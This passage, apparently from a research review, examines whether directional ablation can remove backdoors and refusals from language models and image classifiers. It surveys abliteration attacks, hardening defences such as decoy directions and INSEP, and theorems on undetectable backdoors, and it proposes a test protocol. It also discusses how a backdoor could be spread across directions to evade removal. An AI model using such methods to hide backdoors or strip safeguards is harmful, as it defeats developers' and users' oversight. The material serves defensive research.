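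s e₁ − (s/m)(e₁ + … + e_m)

The component along e₁ is now s(1 − 1/m), so most of the signal remains when m is large:

| Number of directions, m | Length of the average shift | Signal left along the direction in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of s | 0% |
| 2 | 71% of s | 50% |
| 10 | 32% of s | 90% |
| 100 | 10% of s | 99% |

Repeating the method doesn't help, because the average shift is zero after the first ablation, which leaves no mean difference to delete. Linear erasure would remove no more, since it only equalises the means. Deleting the whole ten-dimensional subspace removes the signal completely.

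Variation between inputs protects the backdoor. If every input used all ten directions in equal proportions, the shift would always be s × r, and one ablation would remove all of it.

Even then, a backdoor that keeps 90% of its signal may stop working. With m = 10, the shift after ablation has a component of 0.9s along e₁ and −0.1s along each of the other nine directions. If a later layer adds the ten components together, the sum is 0.9s − 9 × 0.1s = 0, and the behaviour disappears. The backdoor survives only if later layers respond to the directions separately, for example with one neuron per direction that fires when its own component exceeds 0.5s.

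If the planted behaviour always begins with the same word, the last layers must raise that word's score whichever direction the trigger used earlier. A single direction in those layers may then capture the effect, but deleting it could also stop the model from producing that word when it should.

Image classifiers provide some evidence of this convergence. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) averaged the trigger's shift over 100 pairs of images and subtracted the average from triggered activations at one of five depths. In the example above, this would change the trigger's shift exactly as ablation would. The table gives the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 images that one network classified correctly after the subtraction. WaNet's trigger warps the image, and InputAware generates a different pattern for each image.

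| Trigger | No repair | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.3 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 91.8 |
| WaNet | 3.9 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 | 91.2 |
| InputAware | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 | 91.3 |

For InputAware, the average shift was almost useless until the last depth. A plausible but untested explanation is that each image's trigger first moved the activation in a different direction, and the network later merged these shifts into one. Ahlers and colleagues didn't count the directions or try deleting several at an earlier depth.

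A varying trigger doesn't always cause this problem. SSBA's trigger differs between images, yet deleting one direction removed the backdoor. WaNet also changes different pixels in different images, and the same edit reduced its ASR from 75.8% to zero in a CIFAR-100 model. The WaNet result is less convincing because, as with TrojanNN, recall for the target class also fell, from 75% to 14%.

### Estimating the subspace

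A defender who knows the trigger can look for several directions instead of one. They stack the paired differences as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. The right singular vectors with the largest singular values span the subspace in which the trigger causes most of its changes. If U is a matrix with k of these vectors as its columns, the edit is

h′ = h − U Uᵀh

In the ten-direction example without noise, the decomposition gives ten equal singular values followed by zeros. The vectors it returns may be mixtures of e₁ to e₁₀ rather than the original directions, but they span the same subspace, so deleting them has the same effect. In practice, singular values usually fall more gradually, so the defender might have to increase k until the behaviour stops.

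The defender shouldn't subtract the average difference before this step, because that would remove r from the data and leave only nine dimensions to find. Kim and colleagues subtract it when they estimate their refusal directions, but they also keep the mean direction.

The defender needs enough pairs for every direction to appear. With ten equally common directions, 100 random pairs would miss any of them less than 0.03% of the time. With 100 directions, they would miss about 37 on average. The defender needs even more pairs if the model uses some directions less often than others. If the model uses one direction only for legal questions, and the defender's prompts don't include any, the defender won't find it however much computation they use.

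Noise matters too, because a trigger also changes activations in ways that have nothing to do with the backdoor. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 1 in each of d coordinates. By a standard result of random matrix theory, the singular vectors start to carry information about the subspace only when the number of pairs n exceeds roughly

d × m²/s⁴

With d = 4,096 and s = 6, this is about 320 pairs for ten directions and 32,000 for a hundred, and a good estimate would take several times more. Kim and colleagues and Ahlers and colleagues used about 100 pairs to estimate one average direction. That would be too few for ten directions of this strength. For stronger signals, noise matters much less, and the main concern is again whether every direction appears in the sample.

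These numbers are manageable because the defender can insert the trigger into any prompt, and each pair requires only two runs of the model. Spreading the backdoor over ten directions would make it harder to delete but wouldn't prevent deletion. Thousands of directions would be much harder to estimate, and deleting them would leave the model with far fewer dimensions for its other computations.

### What a larger deletion costs

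If ordinary activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, deleting ten would remove 0.24% of the variation, and deleting 1,000 would remove 24%. Real activations vary less evenly, so the damage depends on which directions the defender deletes. Deleting a set of perpendicular vectors removes a share of a useful direction's squared length equal to the sum of its squared cosines with those vectors, so deleting more of them can only increase the loss. If a useful direction has a cosine of 0.2 with each of ten such vectors, deleting one removes 4% of its squared length and deleting all ten removes 40%.

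*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows how much the choice of subspace matters. It deleted ten-dimensional subspaces from language models and tested whether a classifier could still identify the language of the text. Deleting a subspace estimated from differences between languages cut the accuracy of a classifier trained beforehand to between 24% and 36% in three models, but only to 94.6% in a fourth. Deleting ten random dimensions left it at 100%. Deleting ten dimensions chosen without language labels, only because activations varied a lot along them, also lowered accuracy substantially in the first three models.

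Even so, a new classifier trained after the deletion could still identify the language, so the ten estimated directions had not captured all the information about it. A defender who deletes an estimated backdoor subspace could likewise leave some information about the backdoor behind, which the model might or might not still use.

Finding many directions doesn't prove that a behaviour depends on all of them. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fitted directions for different kinds of harmful content and compared deleting all of them with deleting only the dominant one. Both deletions slightly reduced the success of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and neither made the model much less useful. The similar results suggest that the directions overlapped heavily. A defender who counted them as separate would have overestimated how widely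 the concept was spread.

### Has anyone built such a backdoor?

No one appears to have published a backdoor deliberately built to use many input-dependent directions and tested against subspace ablation, though this is hard to establish. Some existing work comes close. InputAware varies the trigger with the image, but Ahlers and colleagues subtracted only an average shift and left backdoors that may require several shifts to future work. The m-way attack uses several triggers, but researchers tested it against SPECTRE, which removes training examples rather than directions in a finished model.

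*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies language models that each contain eight backdoors. It removes one backdoor at a time and examines what happens to the others. Each backdoor has its own trigger and behaviour, so a defender could treat them as eight separate problems. The harder case would be a single trigger that leads to one behaviour through many directions, where the defender might not know which direction a given input will use.

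The nearest natural example may be the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, which partly survived when Karayalçin and colleagues deleted one direction. They didn't report whether deleting a second or third direction would have removed it completely.

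## What has been learned from training refusal to survive ablation?

Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals by directional ablation (abliteration), and developers want refusals that survive this. An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive directional ablation has much the same technical problem. Both control training and want a behaviour to persist after somebody deletes the directions that carry it, without making the model less useful. Researchers have tested hardened refusals against ablation, so this work is the most direct evidence on whether training can make a behaviour survive it.

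### How many directions does refusal use?

Arditi and colleagues needed only one direction per model to switch refusal on or off. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as "concept cones", which are families of directions built by combining a few basic ones.

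Having several directions makes a behaviour such as refusal harder to ablate only if each direction can sustain it alone, because the ablator then has to find them all. If refusal depends on a chain of steps, each with its own direction, deleting any one of those directions disables refusal.

Wang and colleagues define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably produce a behaviour when added and suppress it when ablated. Using more directions should make little difference. They tried one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For ordinary safety refusals, one direction was enough on both models.

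They also found that different ways of computing the direction worked about equally well, and concluded that distinct directions can control refusal. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because two of their three methods can give nearly the same direction. Clustering with a single cluster gives the mean difference, and singular value decomposition without centring often comes close to it when the average shift is large. Only principal component analysis, which subtracts the mean first, is sure to use something other than the average shift, and it controlled refusal reliably on Qwen but not on Llama.

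The results were very different when the model refused harmless questions because it had been instructed to refuse everything. On Llama, ablating five directions hardly reduced these refusals. On Qwen, ablation changed the model's behaviour but also made many replies incoherent. Directions computed from safety refusals had little effect on instructed refusals. A model can therefore write much the same refusal for two different reasons, and an ablation that removes one kind of refusal may not remove the other.

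Wang and colleagues computed the directions for instructed refusal at the last token of finished replies, when the model had already refused or complied. Those directions may reflect the text of a refusal rather than the decision to refuse, so instructed refusal may not need more than five directions. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem with refusal backdoors by running the model on the same reply after both prompts.

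### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues noted that chat models refuse in short, formulaic sentences and suspected that this concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They fine-tuned three models to give extended refusals, which start with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline the request and explain why. The training data also included ordinary questions and answers to keep the models useful.

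They then abliterated the original and fine-tuned models. For each model, they chose the direction whose removal reduced refusals most while keeping more than 70% of replies coherent. The table gives percentages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Refusals after abliteration, original | Refusals after abliteration, extended | Coherence after abliteration, extended | MMLU before and after abliteration, extended |
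|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 / 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 / 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 / 54.4 |

Abliteration left the original models fully coherent and lowered their MMLU scores by at most 1.6 points. It did more damage to two of the three extended-refusal models. On the smallest, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 26.7 to 49.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the refusal signal over more dimensions and tie it to the model's other abilities.

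Other explanations are possible. A judge model counted any safe reply as a refusal, so an abliterated model that still began with a neutral overview and never reached harmful instructions would be counted as refusing even if it no longer declined. The main comparison also uses the original models, not models given the same amount of extra training on short refusals, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training.

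The researchers tested only the deletion of a single direction, and their measurements suggest that a second would be easy to find. In the smallest retrained model's final activations, the distance between the averages for harmful and benign prompts fell only from 75 to 65 after abliteration, compared with a fall from 76 to 47 in the original model. They take this to mean that the retrained model can still tell the two kinds of prompt apart. But someone could use the remaining gap to compute another direction and delete that too.

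### Decoys

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) corrupt the estimate of the refusal direction used for ablation and leave the refusal mechanism itself unchanged. Their method, DDO, rewrites a few MLP neurons so that when an activation has a refusal component, they add a large vector perpendicular to that component. Activations on harmful and harmless prompts then differ mainly by this decoy vector, so the difference between their means points mostly towards the decoy.

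The researchers prove a limit on how closely the deleted directions can line up with refusal. For an ablator who deletes the k strongest directions in the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts,

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ)

The overlap is 0 if the deleted directions are all perpendicular to the refusal directions and 1 if the two sets share a direction. σ_k is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy, ρ is the size of everything else in the contrast, and ρ_R is the part of that remainder that carries refusal. The formula applies only if σ_k is larger than ρ.

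If harmful prompts shift activations by 1 along the refusal direction and by 10 along a decoy direction, the mean-difference direction is about (0.1, 0.995). Its overlap with the refusal direction is about 0.1, just under the limit of 1/(10 − 1), or about 0.11.

Refusal survives only if the decoy changes relative to the refusal signal, so a small overlap doesn't guarantee survival. Ablating this direction from the shift (1, 10) leaves (0, 0), because the whole shift lies along it. If the decoy had shrunk to 2, the same ablation would turn (1, 2) into about (0.79, −0.08), leaving most of the refusal component in place.

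DDO's decoys may behave this way, because their size grows roughly with the square of the refusal component. An ablation that weakens this component in early layers would therefore weaken the decoy even more. The experiments fit this account but don't prove it. On Llama-3-8B, the undefended model answered 85.1% of harmful requests after standard ablation. Decoys in random perpendicular directions reduced this only to 72.3%, while decoys optimised against a simulated ablation reduced it to 1.8%. Several linear alternatives failed once the ablator recomputed the direction on the defended model, which then answered 68% to 92% of harmful requests.

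The defence only slightly reduced the model's MMLU score, from 68.1% to 66.8%, and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests it answered, from 94.8% to 91.6%. In five other model families, the defended models answered at most 8% of harmful requests after standard ablation.

### Estimating the direction again

After deleting one direction, someone ablating a model can compute a new one on the edited model and delete both. Muhamed and colleagues tried up to eight rounds of this on Llama-3-8B. They compared DDO with three defences that fine-tune the model. RepBend and circuit breakers change the activations that harmful requests produce, and ReFAT trains the model to keep refusing while a direction is missing. Without ablation, the undefended model scored 7.89 out of ten for conversation quality.

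| Defence | Harmful requests answered, single estimate | Harmful requests answered, worst of eight rounds | Conversation quality after round eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 6.17 |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 4.01 |
| DDO | 1.8% | 65% | 5.82 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 5.90 |

Every defence did well against ablation based on a single estimate but failed when the estimate was repeated. Circuit breakers had the best result in the first test and the worst in the second, so resistance to standard ablation is little evidence of resistance to repeated ablation. Repeated ablation also lowered conversation quality by at least 1.7 points.

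The figures for DDO come from two versions. The version in the repeated test used eight groups of decoy neurons that respond to slightly different signals, which gives the ablator more decoys to remove. But if the total strength B is fixed, k equally strong decoys can each have strength of only B/√k, so each of four decoys is half as strong as a single decoy would be. Using more decoys should therefore help against an ablator who deletes many directions but hurt against one who deletes a single direction.

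Muhamed and colleagues found this pattern. Going from one group to four raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 10% to 27% when the ablator deleted one direction, but lowered it from 5% to 2% when the ablator deleted 16. In another of their experiments, however, the model with a single group answered 39% of harmful requests when the ablator deleted 16 directions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

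### Removing the mean difference

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train the model so that there is little mean difference left to estimate. They measure separability along the mean-difference direction as

d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless)

where m and v are the mean and variance of the activations' components along that direction. If the means are 10 and 4 and both variances are 1, d is 18. Shrinking all the activations doesn't lower d, because it shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

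INSEP lowers d during training while preserving the original model's refusals and ordinary answers. It recomputes the direction as the model changes and concentrates on the prompts that are still easiest to separate. Tan and Shokri used a very similar method for image backdoors in 2019, but INSEP targets the quantity that an ablator uses.

On Llama-3.2-1B, training lowered the AUROC along the mean-difference direction from 0.997 to 0.488, which is about chance. A linear probe that also accounted for the covariance of the activations still had an AUROC of 0.999. Some difference in the activations has to remain, because the model still responds differently to the two kinds of prompt.

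Brugere and colleagues then ablated the probe's direction as well. They scored harm from 0 to 1 with a classifier that measures how fully a reply complies with a harmful request.

| Model | Direction ablated | AUROC along the direction | Harm after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Mean difference | 0.997 | 0.540 |
| Undefended | Probe | 1.000 | 0.395 |
| INSEP | Mean difference | 0.488 | 0.032 |
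| INSEP | Probe | 0.999 | 0.036 |

A nearly perfect detector was therefore useless for removing refusal. The same probe direction already separated the prompts at the first layer of the original model, before the model could have decided whether to refuse. Brugere and colleagues infer that the direction tracks what the prompt is about. Here, training produced a gap between detecting a behaviour and controlling it. Antoun and colleagues had found the same gap in backdoors that nobody had hidden.

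Reduced separability accounts for only part of INSEP's protection. After standard ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.80 and the INSEP model had 0.05. A version that kept the behavioural training but left out every step that targeted separability scored 0.43. So about half of the improvement came from training the model to refuse more robustly, including after it has begun to agree to a request.

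INSEP also works mainly at the final token of the prompt, where the ablator usually computes the direction. When the ablator could search the last five positions on Llama-3.2-1B, the worst-case harm score was 0.33. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced it to 0.13.

### Seven defences against five attacks

Brugere and colleagues also ran the widest comparison so far, testing seven defences on eight base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Two of the defences were INSEP and ReFAT. Another two were designed for abliteration: ART trains the model to resist abliteration, while AMRA replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes and adjusts later components to read them. The remaining three were general safety methods, namely circuit breakers, LAT, which trains the model under disturbed activations, and Booster, which defends against harmful fine-tuning.

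Four of the five attacks edit the weights. The first ablates the mean difference, and the second, an affine version of the first, also adds an offset. The third ablates several local directions found among harmful prompts. The fourth is Heretic, a public tool that automatically searches for an effective edit. The fifth attack, prefilling, starts the model's reply with words of agreement.

The table gives harm scores averaged across the base models. Coherence is the lowest share of coherent replies for any base model. The overall score is the product of safety (1 minus the average harm), the worst of three measures of reply quality, and the share of MMLU accuracy the model retains.

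| Defence | Mean difference | Affine | Several directions | Heretic | Prefilling | Lowest coherence | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.954 | 0.799 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.621 | 0.563 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.970 | 0.556 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 | 0.658 | 0.517 |
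| Booster | 0.353 | 0.387 | 0.229 | 0.645 | 0.273 | 0.103 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 | 0.990 | 0.469 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 | 0.975 | 0.391 |
| AMRA | 0.126 | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.378 |

INSEP had the highest overall score on every base model. AMRA also had low harm scores, but often because the model no longer wrote sensible replies. On Gemma-2-2B, only 17% of the AMRA-trained model's replies answered the question. LAT resisted the affine edit and prefilling but not ordinary ablation or Heretic, so a benchmark with only one attack could have ranked it near the top or near the bottom, depending on the attack.

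Deleting several directions was the most effective attack on INSEP for four of the eight models, which fits a defence that targets only one direction. Even so, the average harm score was just 0.113. INSEP was much weaker on Mistral-7B, where harm scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.37. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.3 to 3.8 points on four of the models and didn't lower it on the others. On Phi-4, it raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 10% to 22%.

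How well the other defences work depends heavily on the base model and on who did the training. ReFAT did worse than no defence in Brugere and colleagues' tests, although it held up well against a single estimate in Muhamed and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B. Muhamed and colleagues used a published ReFAT model, while Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild the method from its description. Circuit breakers did almost nothing on Qwen models in either study. Tuning helped some defences considerably, but even after 100 tuning trials on Qwen2.5-7B, none of the four competitors tuned this way matched untuned INSEP.

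The benchmark also has important gaps. It leaves out extended refusals and DDO, and Brugere and colleagues didn't try repeating the estimate over several rounds, which defeated every defence in the other study. The ablator's prompts came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts. A check with unrelated prompts also gave low harm, but only on Llama-3.2-1B.

The benchmark also did not include an ablation that matches whole distributions of activations. Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026) developed one based on optimal transport, which turns one cloud of points into another with as little movement as possible. It gives activations on harmful prompts the same mean and covariance as those on harmless ones. According to Brugere and colleagues, it removes refusals that can survive an edit to the mean alone. It is an obvious attack to try on INSEP, which targets the means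 and variances along one direction and leaves other differences in place. Nobody has shown whether INSEP, DDO or extended refusals would survive it.

### How far does the comparison with backdoors hold?

Refusal has to work for thousands of topics, and anyone trying to ablate it has to compare harmful prompts with harmless prompts about other things. The resulting directions mix the decision to refuse with the subject of the request, as INSEP's probe direction seems to. A backdoor is narrower than refusal, and a defender who knows the trigger can avoid this mixing by comparing the same prompts with and without it.

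Exact pairs wouldn't automatically defeat a backdoor trained like INSEP, because the average of the paired differences is the same mean difference that training has made small. The defender would have to search the individual differences for shared directions, and a decoy would appear among them too. If the planted behaviour continued after the defender ablated the decoy direction, the defender could rule it out and try the next one.

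Someone abliterating a chat model can always collect examples of requests it refuses, because everyone knows roughly what those requests are. A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't collect examples that activate it, so the attacker may not need decoys or inseparability.

Whether the trained behaviour is refusal or a backdoor, whoever trains the model has to keep it useful. Work on extended refusals suggests that deleting a behaviour does more damage to a model when that behaviour is tied to ordinary abilities. An attacker could try to tie a backdoor to ordinary abilities too, and overlap can arise without any such effort, as in the refusal backdoors that Kim and colleagues studied. However, a model has to understand harmful subjects for many legitimate reasons, while it rarely needs to recognise an arbitrary trigger string. A defender can therefore often delete much more of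 what the trigger changes without making the model much less useful.

A backdoor's defender may also have tools that the ablator lacks in these experiments. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the ablator can't obtain the model from before the defence was added, but a backdoor's defender can often download the public model from which the suspect one was made. Resistance to ablation also gave almost no protection against further training. After a short fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. A defender who knows the trigger could similarly retrain the model, as Kim and colleagues did with mixed results in their overwrite fine-tuning.

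Removing a backdoor also requires a higher success rate than removing refusal. Someone who abliterates a model may be satisfied if it answers 58% of harmful requests, since they can rephrase the rest. If someone defending against a backdoor had the same success rate, the planted behaviour would still appear on 42% of triggered prompts. The repeated ablations that broke every refusal defence on Llama-3-8B would therefore have left a working backdoor and made the model noticeably worse at conversation.

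## What can be proved or tested about removal?

Repeated ablation broke every refusal defence that Muhamed and colleagues tested, but a behaviour trained differently might survive it. A proof could settle whether such behaviours exist or whether some defence always works. The main theorems about backdoors don't cover directional ablation, but they show how much the answer depends on the kind of model and on what the defender knows.

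### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, such as a bank that wants to screen loan applications. The trainer keeps a secret key, which lets them alter any application slightly so that the classifier reverses its decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.)

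A trainer can hide a backdoor in any model from a customer who can only send inputs and read outputs. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, so finding an input that sets off the backdoor would require forging a signature. The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Forgery is just as hard for someone who can read the weights, although they might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

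A stronger theorem covers a customer who has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove it for two kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights. In the first kind, known as random Fourier features, the decision is the sign of

Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

Training sets only the output weights w_i, while g_i and b_i are random. A dishonest trainer draws the g_i from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The second kind of network uses a different nonlinear function and relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint signal in only a few coordinates of noisy data. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE can't detect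 either backdoor unless they can solve these problems.

The Fourier network also shows how much the choice of layer can matter for ablation. If a clean input has the hidden activation h, the same input with the trigger has the activation −h. Suppose the defender deletes the subspace spanned by the columns of U. Then

(I − UUᵀ)(−h) = −(I − UUᵀ)h

so the trigger still reverses the decision, however many directions the defender deletes. At the input, however, the trigger always adds the same vector k. A defender who has one input with and without the trigger can find k by subtraction. Deleting its direction makes x and x + k identical, so the trigger stops working, although the edit might also change decisions on clean inputs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the inspector has neither the key nor a triggered input.

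### Why this doesn't settle the case of ordinary networks

In an ordinary network, training changes every layer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the weights of a pre-trained model don't follow a known distribution, so the proof has no clear standard for a clean model.

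According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a later construction extends the result to a class of neural networks and language models, but it needs a stronger tool, indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from, and it is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to bring cryptographic undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers. These constructions are deliberately designed, so they don't show that training on poisoned data, or with an added penalty, produces an undetectable backdoor.

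Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same outputs but gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever the loss. Fine-tuning can therefore fail completely as a repair. But a defender would notice that the weights weren't changing, and the theorem doesn't cover direct edits such as weight orthogonalisation.

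### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor can still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. The chance of an error in at least one of the three steps is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare, without the user having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

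To do the same for a machine-learning model, the defender needs the suspect model to be accurate on average and the true labels to follow a simple enough pattern. The defender can check the model's accuracy on a small sample, but usually has to assume that the pattern is simple enough. The defender doesn't need the weights, the activations or the trigger.

One theorem applies when each input is a string of +1s and −1s, with all strings equally likely. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of their entries, such as x₁x₃. The theorem also requires the true labels to be close to a function whose nonzero weights all have size at least τ, and the suspect model's mean squared error to be at most (τ/6)². A backdoor that keeps the model this accurate can shift each weight in the sum by at most τ/3.

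If τ = 0.3, weights that belong in the function have a size of at least 0.2 in the suspect model, while those that don't are at most 0.1. The defender can therefore tell which products matter. The defender then re-estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples, so the attacker has almost no influence on the final model. The theorem covers shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few entries.

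A second theorem covers labels that are close to a linear function of n numbers, with inputs spread uniformly over a convex region. The defender can get a safe prediction for any one input, even if the attacker chose it. They query the model at two random points on a line through that input, extrapolate linearly from the two outputs to the input, and take the median over many repetitions. Each point is uniformly distributed on its own, so corrupting the area around the input doesn't help the attacker. The same corruption defeats randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over nearby inputs. The method loses precision, however. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the suspect model must be accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs, which is δ/20,000 when n = 1,000.

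Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that when the labels have no structure, no method that only queries the suspect model can do much better than training a new one. Their positive results don't cover text, because prompts aren't uniformly distributed and nobody has shown that a good reply is a simple function of the prompt.

### When defence is possible in principle

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the whole model and must decide whether a particular input sets off a backdoor. They define a game:

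1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary yes/no function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

The main condition is that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, f and f* would be interchangeable, and no defence could work.

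With unlimited computing time, the defender wins almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. The defender repeatedly draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function from the labelled sample. The defender then takes a vote among the new functions' outputs on the suspicious input. Most samples contain no altered inputs, so the vote usually matches f. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote, that points to a backdoor.

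For example, if ε = 0.001, a sample of 200 inputs has at most about a 20% chance of containing an altered one. With d = 10 and enough votes, the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 85% of the time, rising to 98.5% if ε = 0.0001. Large neural networks are much harder to defend in this way because their VC dimension typically grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. With a billion weights, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

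A defender with limited computing time can still succeed if functions in the given class can be learned efficiently. However, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, or for all neural networks, since networks can simulate such circuits. The proof relies on deliberately obfuscated programs, which Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce. They find it more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense.

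They also describe a defence that examines how the model reaches its answer, as activation-based detectors do. In a decision tree, a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a long path, so the defender flags inputs that follow one. A similar check can fail for logical formulas. One example formula has a backdoor that only one input triggers, yet on random inputs every gate receives each combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. A defender who checked the gates one by one would therefore find nothing unusual about the trigger. Rewriting the formula in another form exposes the backdoor.

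### A repair can pass its own test

The theorems don't establish whether ablation removes backdoors from ordinary trained networks, so researchers have to test it. They usually apply the original trigger to the repaired model, but *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026) shows why that may not be enough. It looks for alternative triggers, which are different changes to an image that cause the same planted behaviour.

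The researchers computed a mean-difference direction at the layer just before the final classifier. For each image, they then searched for a small change that made the model predict the attacker's class and moved the activation along this direction. They did this after repairing CIFAR-10 models with BAN, which fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, or with neural attention distillation (NAD). The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Random guessing would give about 10%.

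| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Blended picture | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| InputAware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Both repairs mostly stopped the original trigger, but the alternative triggers still succeeded on most images. The researchers also fine-tuned models on triggered images with their correct labels, as a defender who knew the trigger might. This brought the original trigger's success close to chance except for InputAware, but alternative triggers often still worked.

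These alternative triggers may not use the backdoor. Small, carefully chosen changes can also fool networks without a backdoor, and the researchers don't report running the same search on clean models. On backdoored CIFAR-10 models, an ordinary search that ignored the direction succeeded on 97% to 99% of images for three of the four backdoors. Movement along the direction is also weak evidence, because at this layer the direction mainly raises the score of the attacker's class, so any image that the model mistakes for that class would probably move the same way.

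The study tested fine-tuning, not directional ablation. If the original and alternative triggers share a direction, deleting it could stop both from working, whereas fine-tuning against one trigger may leave the other working. Testing this would require searching for alternative triggers after ablation and running the same search on a clean model.

### A test of directional ablation

Kim and colleagues didn't test NEEDLE on backdoors designed to evade it, and they leave open whether a model can relearn a backdoor after its removal. A fuller test would cover both questions:

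1. The defenders fix their method in advance, including how they estimate directions and which layers they edit. The attackers know the method and control training, but they don't see the prompts that the defenders will use.
2. The attackers train backdoors under increasing pressure to survive the edit, until the backdoor fails or the model becomes clearly worse. Stopping earlier could mislead, as it would have with the backdoor that evaded LCF only at the highest pressure.
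3. The defenders measure attack success before and after the edit, using new prompts. They also measure general ability and how often the planted behaviour appears without the trigger.
4. They repeat the edit with random directions.
5. They estimate the direction again on the edited model and delete that one too, for several rounds.
6. They delete subspaces of one, two, four, eight and more directions, until the behaviour stops or general ability falls.
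7. They retrain the edited model briefly and check whether the backdoor returns.

Deleting a random direction is a weak control for deleting the backdoor direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, so deleting it will rarely change anything. A fairer control deletes random directions along which ordinary activations vary about as much as they do along the backdoor direction. If this also stops the backdoor behaviour, deleting the backdoor direction probably works by damaging the model.

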